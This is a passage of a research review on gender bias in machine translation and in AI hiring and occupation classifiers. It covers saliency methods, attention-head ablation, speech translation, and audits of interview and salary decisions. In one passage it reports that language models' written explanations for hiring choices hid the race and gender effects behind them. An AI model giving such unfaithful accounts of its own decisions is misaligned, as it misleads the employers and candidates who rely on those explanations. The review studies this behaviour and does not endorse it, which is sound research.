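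The occupation itself affected accuracy more for women than for men. In German, the larger of two M2M-100 models lost 13 percentage points of accuracy for men when the occupation was stereotypically female, but 31 points for women when it was stereotypically male. This model showed the same imbalance in all 20 languages, though it was tiny in Hindi and Urdu.

Renduchintala and Williams also invented occupations such as "farper" and "plumbervist", which should carry no stereotype. The models still did better with masculine cues than with feminine ones, which is consistent with a masculine default. But the invented words were not perfectly neutral. Accuracy on "nurson" was the highest of any invented word for women and the lowest for men, presumably because it resembles "nurse".

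### Swapping the noun in real sentences

These tests use artificial sentences and adjectives that researchers already suspected of having gender links. Gonen and Webster (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, looked for such links in ordinary text without choosing the words in advance. They took 29,330 sentences from a Reddit forum about careers and kept the 4,016 that mentioned exactly one person and didn't reveal that person's gender. BERT then proposed ten replacements for the noun in each sentence, which gave 40,160 pairs. Google Translate translated both sentences in each pair, and a program flagged the pair if the person's gender differed between the two translations.

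In one pair, the writer asks about the chances of becoming a counselor or a nurse. The French translations were the masculine "conseiller" and the feminine "infirmière". The method also revealed a link between "fighter" and the masculine that was missing from earlier word lists.

The program flagged between 592 and 1,012 pairs per language, or about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. Human annotators accepted only between a tenth and a third of these. The main source of false alarms was nouns with a fixed grammatical gender, such as the French "victime" (victim), which is feminine even when it refers to a man.

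A low rate of flagged pairs doesn't show that translations are fair, because a swap from one masculine translation to another isn't flagged. In a random sample of unflagged French pairs, "manager" was masculine 685 times and feminine once. The gender a word is linked to can also depend on the target language. Among the accepted pairs, "teacher" was masculine seven times and feminine once in French, but masculine four times and feminine 29 times in Spanish. In one Spanish pair, Google Translate used the feminine "maestra" for "teacher" and the masculine "profesor" for "lecturer".

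### Context with no information about gender

The previous sentence can also change the gender a model chooses. Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, trained small translation models that read either one sentence at a time or a sentence together with the one before it. They gave each model a correct translation and a version with the other gender, and counted the model as right if it gave the correct version a higher probability.

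They first used English texts in which the previous sentence could reveal the person's gender. In German, this context raised accuracy for women from 16 to 47 per cent and left accuracy for men at about 92 per cent. The gain was larger for women in stereotypically female occupations (from 17 to 56 per cent) than for women in stereotypically male ones (from 18 to 40 per cent). As with the adjectives, a gender cue worked better when it matched the stereotype.

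Gete and Etchegoyhen then translated sentences from Basque parliamentary text into Spanish. Neither the sentences nor their context revealed the gender. Adding the context lowered accuracy for women from 10 to 2 per cent and raised it for men from 90 to 98 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed at 50 per cent because half of the correct answers were feminine. When they replaced the context with sentences from TED talks, accuracy was 12 per cent for women and 88 per cent for men, so extra text alone didn't cause the shift. Gete and Etchegoyhen suggest that the parliamentary context marked the text as political, a domain in which masculine forms dominate.

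On this explanation, the topic affects the model's choice of gender much as the date does in McMilin's sentences, since it reveals nothing about the individual. But the evidence is thin. Every percentage in this part of the study is an even number, which would fit a test with 50 sentences per gender. If so, the fall from 10 to 2 per cent amounts to four sentences.

### Contrastive saliency

Researchers who test by substitution must decide what to change. A saliency method instead scores every input word by how strongly the output seems to depend on it. The score usually comes from a derivative, which estimates how much the output would change if the numbers representing that word changed slightly.

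An ordinary saliency score for the German "Berater" (a male adviser) would reflect everything that led the model to write about an adviser. A contrastive score reflects only what led it to write "Berater" rather than "Beraterin", the feminine form. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, applied this method to 60 natural English sentences that leave a person's gender open. Their procedure has six steps:

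1. Translate the English sentence into German with OPUS-MT, which might produce "der Berater".
2. Write a second translation by hand that differs only in gender, with "die Beraterin".
3. Find the first place where the two translations differ, here the article, and keep everything before it the same.
4. Score each English word by its effect on the model's preference for "der" over "die".
5. Scale the scores so that they add up to 1, then drop the noun for the person, articles, punctuation and the marker that ends the sentence.
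6. Select the highest-scoring words until they make up 20 per cent of the remaining total.

One sentence describes how a scotch maker could engage with a consumer who might otherwise throw the bottle away. The words with the highest scores for the gender of "consumer" were "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). If all 30 words in the sentence had equal scores, each would have about 0.033. The top score is little more than twice that, so no single word dominates.

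OPUS-MT translated 88.3 per cent of the people as men and 11.7 per cent as women. Twenty people had also read each sentence, chosen a gender and marked any words that influenced them. The majority chose a woman in 33.3 per cent of the sentences. Of the words that the saliency method selected, 83.3 per cent had been marked by at least one person and 68.3 per cent by at least two.

The selected words that nobody had marked showed no clear pattern and included numbers and the surname Oreskovich. Verbs were the largest group among them, at 37.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent of all the selected words. With only 60 sentences, a few words could account for this difference. Most of the selected words were grammatically close to the noun, while people also marked more distant words, partly because they marked whole phrases such as "making fun of me".

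A substitution test could show whether verbs affect the translation. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) provides a suitable set of sentences for English and German, combining 100 occupations with 42 gender-stereotyped verbs and 20 adjectives.

### How much overlap chance would produce

An overlap of 83 per cent sounds high, but with 20 annotators per sentence, even random marking could produce it. Suppose each annotator marks each word with a probability of 10 per cent, which is about two words in a sentence of average length. The chance that at least one of them marks a given word is

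1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

and the chance that at least two do is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.61

Any method of selecting words, even random selection, would then show an overlap of about 88 per cent, or 61 per cent under the stricter rule. The observed overlaps are 83 and 68 per cent respectively.

Real annotators don't mark words at random. If they all marked the same few words, most words would have no mark and chance overlap would be much lower. The right baseline is therefore the share of all eligible words that at least one annotator marked. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues selected words until these made up half of the total score, the overlap fell only to 75 per cent. Annotators had marked most of the lower-scoring words too, so the baseline may be high. A comparison with randomly drawn words from the same sentences would show how much of the overlap exceeds chance.

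Overlap also doesn't show that a word pushed people and the model in the same direction. *You Shall Know a Word's Gender by the Company it Keeps* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the translation system DeepL, compared two sentences about a therapist. In the headline "Kensington massage therapist jailed for sexually assaulting clients", people took the therapist for a man, but DeepL used the feminine. In the other sentence, where the therapist gives a client advice about dating, people imagined a woman, but DeepL used the masculine.

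In the 2024 study, context influenced people more than it influenced DeepL. People changed the gender they associated with a noun in 44 per cent of cases, on average, when they saw it in a sentence instead of alone. DeepL changed the gender in 17 per cent. Of 892 ambiguous sentences, DeepL translated 75 per cent with a masculine form and 6.6 per cent with a feminine one, and the rest were neutral or mistranslated. The researchers then picked 60 sentences with a wider spread of genders, 18 per cent of them feminine. The 2025 study appears to use the same 60. If so, context was unusually likely to matter in its sentences, and its figure of 88.3 per cent doesn't estimate how often OPUS-MT uses the masculine in ordinary text.

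Hackenbuchner and colleagues removed the end-of-sentence marker, which had some of the highest scores, because they wanted words with content. They also removed the noun for the person, although Gonen and Webster's swaps show that this noun can change the gender by itself. The scores therefore rank only the remaining context words and don't fully explain the model's choice of gender. The researchers don't claim that they do, and *What Triggers My Model?* (Hackenbuchner, 2026), a conference version that adds Spanish, describes the work as exploratory.

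### Switching off attention heads

Ablation means switching off part of a model to test whether the output depends on that part. In 2026, Manna and colleagues applied it to attention heads, which are small components that bring in information from other words while the model is producing one word. TowerInstruct has 1,024 attention heads, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus have 672 each.

Manna and colleagues used only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly with both "he" and "she". They ranked the attention heads by how strongly each attended to the pronoun while the model was writing the occupation and its article. High attention doesn't prove influence, so they used the ranking only to choose which heads to test. They then set the output of the top heads to zero, adding one head at a time up to 20, and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il"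 and "la". They excluded German from this experiment because its articles don't always identify gender.

The table shows how often switching off 4 to 17 attention heads (always less than 3 per cent of the total) changed the preferred article. Each cell gives the share of feminine articles that became masculine, then the share of masculine articles that became feminine.

| Model | Italian | French | Spanish |
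|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 74.3% / 9.5% | 79.1% / 4.3% | 74.7% / 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | 49.6% / 8.2% | 51.9% / 8.1% | 51.1% / 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | 27.2% / 0.6% | 27.8% / 1.4% | 19.2% / 0.6% |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads hardly changed the probabilities, so the effect comes from these particular heads and not from general damage to the model. Forms that went against a stereotype changed more often than forms that agreed with one.

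Manna and colleagues conclude that the heads respond particularly to feminine signals and correct a masculine default. However, the difference between the two figures in each cell doesn't require heads that specialise in "she". The model in the earlier example, which favours the masculine by 9 to 1 without a cue, would show such a difference even if its heads carried "he" and "she" equally well. Removing the information returns the model to those odds, which changes the article to masculine in a sentence with "she" but leaves it masculine in a sentence with "he".

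Sentences with "they" show what each model does without a gendered pronoun. In Italian, TowerInstruct uses the masculine for about 76 per cent of them. If switching off four heads erased the pronoun's effect, about 76 per cent of the feminine articles and 24 per cent of the masculine ones should change. In fact, 74 per cent of the feminine articles and 9.5 per cent of the masculine ones changed. The feminine figure is close to the expected one, but "he" seems to have kept some of its effect, perhaps through other parts of the model. The comparison is approximate because the ablation used sentences that the model finds easy.

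TowerPlus uses the masculine for 89 per cent of the Italian sentences with "they", but losing seven heads changed only 27 per cent of its feminine articles. Most of its information about "she" must therefore have survived. Manna and colleagues also suggest that TowerPlus spreads this information more widely, and note that their ranking misses heads that receive it indirectly.

### Keeping track of two people's pronouns

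A text often contains several pronouns, and a model can pick the wrong one. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied this in ten open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In a typical example, the text calls a technician "they" and then calls a customer "she". The model must complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". Each possible answer points to a different mechanism:

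- "They" follows from binding, in which the model connects the technician with the pronoun stated earlier.
- "She" follows from recency, in which it repeats the latest pronoun.
- "He" follows from the stereotype about technicians.

Trinley and colleagues looked for these mechanisms by copying part of a model's internal state from one sentence into another. If the technician is "she" in the first sentence and "they" in the second, and copying makes the model answer "she" for the second, the copied part carries information about the pronoun. The researchers used a training procedure to search for the part of the state that, when copied, changed the answers in the way expected under each mechanism.

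They ran the full search on six of the models, using sentences designed to isolate one mechanism at a time. The transfers had the predicted effect in 70 to 89 per cent of cases for recency, 52 to 93 per cent for binding and 38 to 95 per cent for stereotype. Recency was the easiest to separate from the others. Binding and stereotype overlapped so much that the part of the state found for one often worked for the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the part found for stereotype worked better than the part found for binding on sentences meant to isolate binding.

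Trinley and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each pronoun. The score for a pronoun a is

score(a) = w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s]

where g is the pronoun stated for the technician, r is the most recent pronoun and s is the stereotypical one. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w are fitted to the model's behaviour.

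They report that the formula explains 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' behaviour. These figures measure how similar two probability distributions are, not how many predictions are correct, and a poor prediction can score well. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, a formula that gives each one third still scores about 0.9. For the largest OLMo model, binding alone scored 0.980, compared with 0.991 for all three mechanisms.

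The differences between versions of the formula are more informative than the overall scores. Removing both recency and stereotype lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.915 to 0.700, while removing binding left it unchanged. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, while binding has only one. The extra weights can also fit a general preference for "he".

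Switching off attention heads gives more direct evidence. Switching off 11 heads that carry the link between an occupation and its pronoun cut the accuracy of the smallest OLMo model from 94 to 16 per cent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head that copies recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46 to 90 per cent. Each test used only 50 sentences, but these changes are far too large to be noise. However, the same procedure had almost no specific effect on the link between occupation and pronoun in Llama-3.1-8B.

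Trinley and colleagues infer that binding and stereotype use the same attention heads, since both involve retrieving a pronoun that goes with an occupation. If they are right, a developer who switched off those heads to suppress a stereotype would also damage the model's ability to retrieve the pronoun a person uses. The head experiment doesn't prove this, because in its published example the technician's stated pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotypical one, so both mechanisms would produce "he".

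### The voice behind "I"

In speech, even a gender-neutral word can carry information about the speaker's gender through their voice. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but Italian requires "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. A system that translates audio directly can use the speaker's voice to choose between them.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* examines how speech translation systems choose gender when translating from English into Spanish, French and Italian. The most accurate system got 77 to 81 per cent of feminine forms and 91 to 94 per cent of masculine forms right, depending on the language. To test it without the voice, the researchers replaced all the information from the audio with zeros. The part of the system that writes the translation then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74 to 81 per cent, compared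 with an average masculine share of 68 to 71 per cent in the training data. For "become" in one sentence, this part alone gave the masculine "diventato" a probability of 85 per cent. With the audio, the full system gave the feminine "diventata" a probability of 99 per cent.

The researchers then looked for the sounds responsible. They divided a picture of the audio, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, into small regions. They hid random regions and measured how this changed the balance between the two forms, which gave each region a contrastive score. Finally, they hid the 1 to 20 per cent of the picture with the highest scores and checked whether the gender changed.

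It did in 37 to 47 per cent of the examples. "I" had the highest score in 36 to 46 per cent of these, compared with 25 to 33 per cent of all examples. The system seems to connect "diventata" to the speaker through "I", much as a text system connects an occupation to "she". Less accurate systems relied on "I" less often.

The highest scores fell on formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and that also differ, on average, between women and men. Earlier researchers had assumed that pitch was what mattered. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every successful test also hid some of the pitch range. Shifting only a speaker's pitch is therefore unlikely to remove the information about gender.

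Hiding the most important sounds changed 52 to 67 per cent of feminine forms but only 19 to 25 per cent of masculine ones. Manna and colleagues' experiment found the same imbalance, and a masculine default explains both results.

A speaker's voice is evidence of their gender but not proof, so a system that infers gender from voice can misgender people whose voices don't fit the patterns it learned. The researchers don't recommend the practice for that reason. They studied older systems because the training data for those systems are public, and newer speech models may work differently.

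### What each method can test

A saliency score is in effect a prediction of how the output would change if the input changed, and in the speech study such predictions often failed. Hiding up to a fifth of the spectrogram left more than half of the gendered forms unchanged. Many of these were masculine forms that the model's masculine default would have preserved anyway, but between a third and a half of the feminine forms also stayed the same. Hackenbuchner and colleagues didn't remove or replace the words they identified, so nobody knows how many of them would change the German translation.

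Replacing a word directly tests its influence on the gender a model chooses, but the replacement usually changes more than one thing. When the system translates into French, for example, replacing "expert" with "victim" changes the noun's grammatical gender regardless of what the system has learned about people. Adding an adjective or changing a date gives a cleaner comparison because the noun stays the same.

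Ablation tests whether a component matters, but it can overstate or understate the component's importance. Setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the comparison with random heads is essential. Ablation can also miss a head's importance if other heads carry the same information, as they probably do in TowerPlus.

Ablation and derivative-based saliency scores both require access to a model's internal numbers, so the evidence from them comes from open models, most of them small. Outside researchers studying closed systems such as Google Translate have to change the input and compare the translations.

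## Occupation and hiring classifiers that read gender from other words

When a model is used in hiring, gender can influence its decisions, such as whom to interview or what salary to offer, without being visible in them. By contrast, when a model writes "he" for a nurse, the gender is visible in the text. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) may rate a candidate lower because of the word "she", or because of other words that are more common in texts about women.

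### Predicting occupations from biographies

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each opened with a name and one of 28 job titles, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed that opening and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The most common occupation was professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the least common was rapper, with 1,406. They determined each person's gender from pronouns, so the dataset covers only people called "he" or "she".

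The main measure was the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The simplest classifier, which uses the words in a biography but ignores their order, correctly classified 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones. In general, the true positive rate was lower for the gender that was underrepresented in an occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the share of women and the gender gap in true positive rates was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

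Part of this gap came directly from pronouns and titles. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and swapped words such as "she" and "he", between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The classifiers labelled some female rappers as rappers only when their pronouns were changed to male ones. With the original pronouns, the simplest classifier labelled 14.7 per cent of these women as models.

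They then retrained the classifiers on biographies without first names, gendered pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the classifiers did not need these words to predict occupations. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

### How other words become proxies

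A proxy is a feature that stands in for information a classifier doesn't have. In an invented example, 15 per cent of surgeons and 90 per cent of nurses are women, and there are equally many of each. The word "husband" appears in 5 per cent of women's biographies and 1 per cent of men's, whatever their job. Its frequency in each occupation is then

- surgeons: 0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.6%
- nurses: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 1% = 4.6%

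A biography containing "husband" is 2.9 times as likely to describe a nurse as a surgeon, although having a husband has nothing to do with either job. Among women, the word is equally common in both occupations, so it adds nothing if the classifier also has the pronoun. Deleting the pronoun makes "husband" useful to the classifier as a sign of gender.

The neural network in *Bias in Bios* behaved much as one would expect from this example. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a version of it to predict gender from biographies without names or pronouns. The words it weighted most heavily were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The network that predicted occupations gave "women" more weight when its training text had no names or pronouns. These weights don't prove that the word changed any prediction, and the network also gave "women" some weight in occupations with no gender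 gap.

Deleting those five words as well wouldn't solve the problem. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the classifiers identified gender from the remaining text with 65.5 to 68.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So many words correlated with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it infeasible to delete them all. Some of these words may also carry information about a person's work, since women and men can have different specialisms within an occupation.

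Recommendation letters contain similar traces of gender. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers replaced the names and pronouns in letters for a medical residency programme with female ones. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63 per cent accuracy. Masking the remaining words that most revealed gender reduced accuracy only to 60 per cent. These figures are harder to interpret than those for the biographies because, if the letters describe more applicants of one gender, always guessing that gender would be right more than half the time.

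### From a gap in recognition to a smaller share of women

Suppose a recruiter uses the surgeon classifier to find candidates. Let π be the share of women among surgeons, a the true positive rate for women and b the rate for men. The share of women among the surgeons whom the classifier recognises is

πa ÷ [πa + (1 − π)b]

In the test data, 14.6 per cent of the surgeons were women. The classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of the women and 71 per cent of the men. For every 1,000 surgeons, that is about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women therefore make up 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it recognises, three points less than their share of the test data.

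De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding an imbalance. It occurs whenever the less common gender in an occupation also has the lower true positive rate. Dividing the numbers of women and men shows why the loss can accumulate:

women ÷ men after selection = (women ÷ men before selection) × (a ÷ b)

For surgeons, a ÷ b is 0.77, so each round of selection at the same rates cuts the ratio of women to men by 23 per cent. After five rounds, women would make up 4.4 per cent of the pool. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a similar process in which the gap also changed with the share of women, and the imbalance grew over time.

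The simulation assumes that each round draws only on people the classifier recognised in the previous round, but real professions also gain new members. The calculation leaves out people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. They would also appear in a recruiter's results and could raise or lower the share of women.

### Social Norm Bias

Giving women and men different cut-offs can close the gap between them while still failing women with the most stereotypically feminine biographies. Suppose a classifier gives four female surgeons probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being surgeons, and the woman with the lowest score has the most stereotypically feminine biography. With a cut-off of 0.5, it recognises two of the four. If it recognises 75 per cent of male surgeons, lowering the cut-off for women to 0.3 brings their rate to 75 per cent as well, but the classifier still doesn't recognise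 the woman with the lowest score.

Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Social Norm Bias* and measured it on the same biographies. Social Norm Bias is an association between a classifier's predictions and how closely a person follows the norms of a gender. To estimate those norms, the researchers trained a second model to predict "she" or "he" from biographies with names and pronouns removed. They weighted the data so women and men counted equally in each occupation, which kept the model from relying on occupation alone. The model outputs a score for how feminine a biography is.

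The measurement then has two steps:

1. Within each occupation, take only the women and correlate the feminine score with the classifier's probability for their true occupation. A negative result means that women with more masculine biographies have an advantage.
2. Across the occupations, correlate these results with the share of women in each occupation. A value near 1 means that the classifier favours masculine biographies most in the most male occupations, and feminine ones most in the most female occupations.

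The table shows the second correlation after separate cut-offs reduced the gap between women and men to zero. The last column shows the result when the feminine score excludes words tied to the occupation. For example, a software engineer's biography can reasonably contain "computer", even though the word is more common in men's biographies.

| How the classifier represents text | Correlation, all words | Correlation, without occupation words |
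|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Changing the cut-offs can't alter these correlations because the women within each occupation stay in the same order. For the two simpler classifiers, the bias is still substantial without the occupation words. For BERT, the only language model of the three, it disappears, so legitimate words may explain all of its 0.46 correlation. The stricter test could also have missed some bias, since it discards about 60 per cent of the vocabulary. Because both steps compare rankings, a high correlation shows a consistent pattern across occupations but not how many women it affects.

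Social Norm Bias doesn't require a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a women's college, which is a proxy for gender because women attend it.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Women's colleges also feature in the best-known case of a hiring system with gender bias. Dastin (2018) reported in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon began in 2014 to build programs to review CVs. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

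By 2015, according to Dastin's sources, Amazon had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as the ability to write code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, including "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but this could not guarantee that they wouldn't use other proxies for gender. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

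The account fits the mechanism behind "husband" in the earlier example, but it is weak evidence about the size of any effect. It relies on five anonymous sources, and the detail about the verbs comes from only one. Dastin gives no figures for how much a word lowered a rating or how many women were affected. The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, which was a reason for closing the project.

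Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them, but said they never used the tool to evaluate candidates. It is therefore unknown whether any woman lost a job because of the tool.

### Interview decisions that mostly favour women

Researchers can test a language model for gender bias in hiring by giving it two applications that differ only in signs of gender, a method economists have long used on human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 13 models and 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement, the models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview to invented candidates with the same education and work history but different names.

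GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave different answers to the man and the woman in 2,577 of 48,048 pairs. It favoured the man in 1,750 of these and the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points across all pairs. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 points (Google's Gemma 4) to 5.80 points (Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku). The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

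Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training reversed the bias. They did not test this, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. Findings about that model also differ between audits. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises a test called JobFair, which found a bias against men in seven of ten models in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 showed significant bias in every industry tested. The same paper describes an audit by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions.

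The wording of the prompt can also determine whether a gap appears. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT CVs with different names and pronouns. Every prompt warned against bias, and with short, simple prompts the models showed almost none. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, and were generally smaller for gender than for race.

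The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description, so those phrases probably don't explain the direction of the gaps. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. In one highly selective setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than male ones, and the gap between Black and white candidates was similar. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which the decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same CV. It listed a background in government and the military as a concern in both explanations, but treated it as a reason for rejection only in Baker's.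 The names differ in race as well as gender, so the pair shows that the explanations are unreliable but does not show that gender changed the decision.

The prompts still left out much of what a recruiter would have, including detailed job descriptions. The experiments therefore show that a model that shows no bias on a simple test may still show it on a realistic one, but they don't measure how large the gap is in any company's hiring.

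### Pay estimates that mostly favour men

A model that prefers to hire women can still offer them less money. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, 120 CVs and asked separately about hiring, qualifications and pay. Across all the models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely to get the job than men with the same CV. If a model hired half the men, it would hire about 57 per cent of the women. The models also generally rated women as more qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The pay gaps were mostly small. Mistral had the largest gaps in individual industries, but its average gap across all industries was less than three cents per dollar.

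Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a more consistent gap. They made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymised CVs by adding a name, a title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases typical of one gender. The male version might describe the candidate as "technical" and a "technical lead", and the female version as "understanding" and a "people manager". The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

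This comparison mixes direct signs of gender, names and pronouns, with phrases that may be proxies for it. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues made crossed versions of 300 CVs, pairing a man's name and pronouns with the feminine phrases and a woman's with the masculine ones. The following example shows the calculation with invented salaries.

| | Masculine phrases | Feminine phrases |
|---|---|---|
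| Man's name and pronouns | $81,000 | $80,400 |
| Woman's name and pronouns | $80,600 | $80,000 |

Changing only the name and pronouns makes a difference of $400 in either column, and changing only the phrases makes a difference of $600 in either row. These add up to the $1,000 difference between the original male and female versions, so the name and pronouns account for 40 per cent of it.

The real experiment used four of the models in both roles, and masculine phrases raised the estimate in all eight cases. A man's name and pronouns had a detectable effect in four of those cases, accounting for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A man whose CV calls him "understanding" would therefore tend to get a lower estimate too, which is consistent with Social Norm Bias.

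The effect of the phrases is less clearly unfair than the effect of the name. A "technical lead" and a "people manager" may do different jobs with different pay, and Keita and colleagues accept that an employer could find some of the phrases relevant. No such reason can justify a higher estimate for "Mr" and "he/him".

### Choosing between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X"

Forcing a model to choose between a man and a woman produces much larger differences. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the models had to choose whether to interview Mr. X or Ms. X, who had the same qualifications. Most of the models favoured men. Ministral chose the woman for 1.4 per cent of the jobs and Gemma 2 for 87.3 per cent, while Llama 3.1 came closest to balance, choosing the woman for 41 per cent.

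Here the proxies for gender are in the job advertisement rather than the CV. Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose the female candidate when an advertisement mentioned empathy, typing or flexible hours, and the male candidate when it mentioned supervision, advanced coding or night shifts. Individual words explained nearly half of the variation in these probabilities on held-out advertisements.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for exactly half of the jobs. As with the biographies, this equalised the totals without changing the order. Women still tended to get different jobs from men, and in most models those jobs paid less. The advertised pay for the women's jobs was about 9 per cent lower with Llama 3.1 and 57 per cent lower with Ministral, but about 16 per cent higher with the older Llama 3.

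The task is unspecified because the two candidates differ only in gender, so the model can base its answer only on gender and the advertisement. The results measure how strongly the models link types of work to women or men. The effect on real shortlists is probably smaller, because real candidates also differ in experience and skills.

### CVs without names

Employers sometimes remove names before anyone reads an application, but the hobbies and activities on a CV can still reveal gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using 100 CVs without names. They created 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one gender and one of four ethnic groups. The hobbies included building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women.

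Gemini 3 Flash then guessed each candidate's gender. Tan and colleagues scored the guesses with F1, which reaches 1 when every guess is right. The score was 0.47 with none of the additions. Adding languages made no difference, but activities then raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The researchers always added the details in this order, so these steps don't show how much each kind would reveal by itself.

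Eighteen models also judged the CVs. When they scored each CV separately, men's versions ranked 0.79 to 1.15 places higher than women's in every ethnic group, in a ranking of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. In direct comparisons with a CV without such details, men's versions did better for Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but women's did better for Malay and Indian candidates. Ethnicity had a larger effect than gender under both methods.

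Some of the added details could be relevant to a job, since an employer might take robotics club membership as a sign of technical interest. But the groups ranked similarly in mostly male, mostly female and mixed occupations, so job relevance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the near-perfect guesses don't show how easily a model could infer gender from an ordinary CV.

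## What the errors do to people

Researchers can easily count how often a model wrongly calls a nurse or a teenager "he", but the count doesn't show whether the error leaves anyone worse off, especially when it doesn't reflect a stereotype. Researchers have seldom asked the people affected. For *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 105 on gender in machine translation. Only 24 involved people in measuring bias. In 18 of the 24, participants judged translations, and in five they were potential users who answered questions about their own experiences and preferences.

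### Which errors people regard as stereotypes

The most direct evidence comes from image search, where a program labels the objects in photographs. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) studied false positives, in which the program reports an object that isn't in the picture. If a program wrongly reports ovens mostly in pictures of women, it has learned a spurious correlation that matches a stereotype. The same pattern of errors with bowls would also be spurious, but it wouldn't match any common belief.

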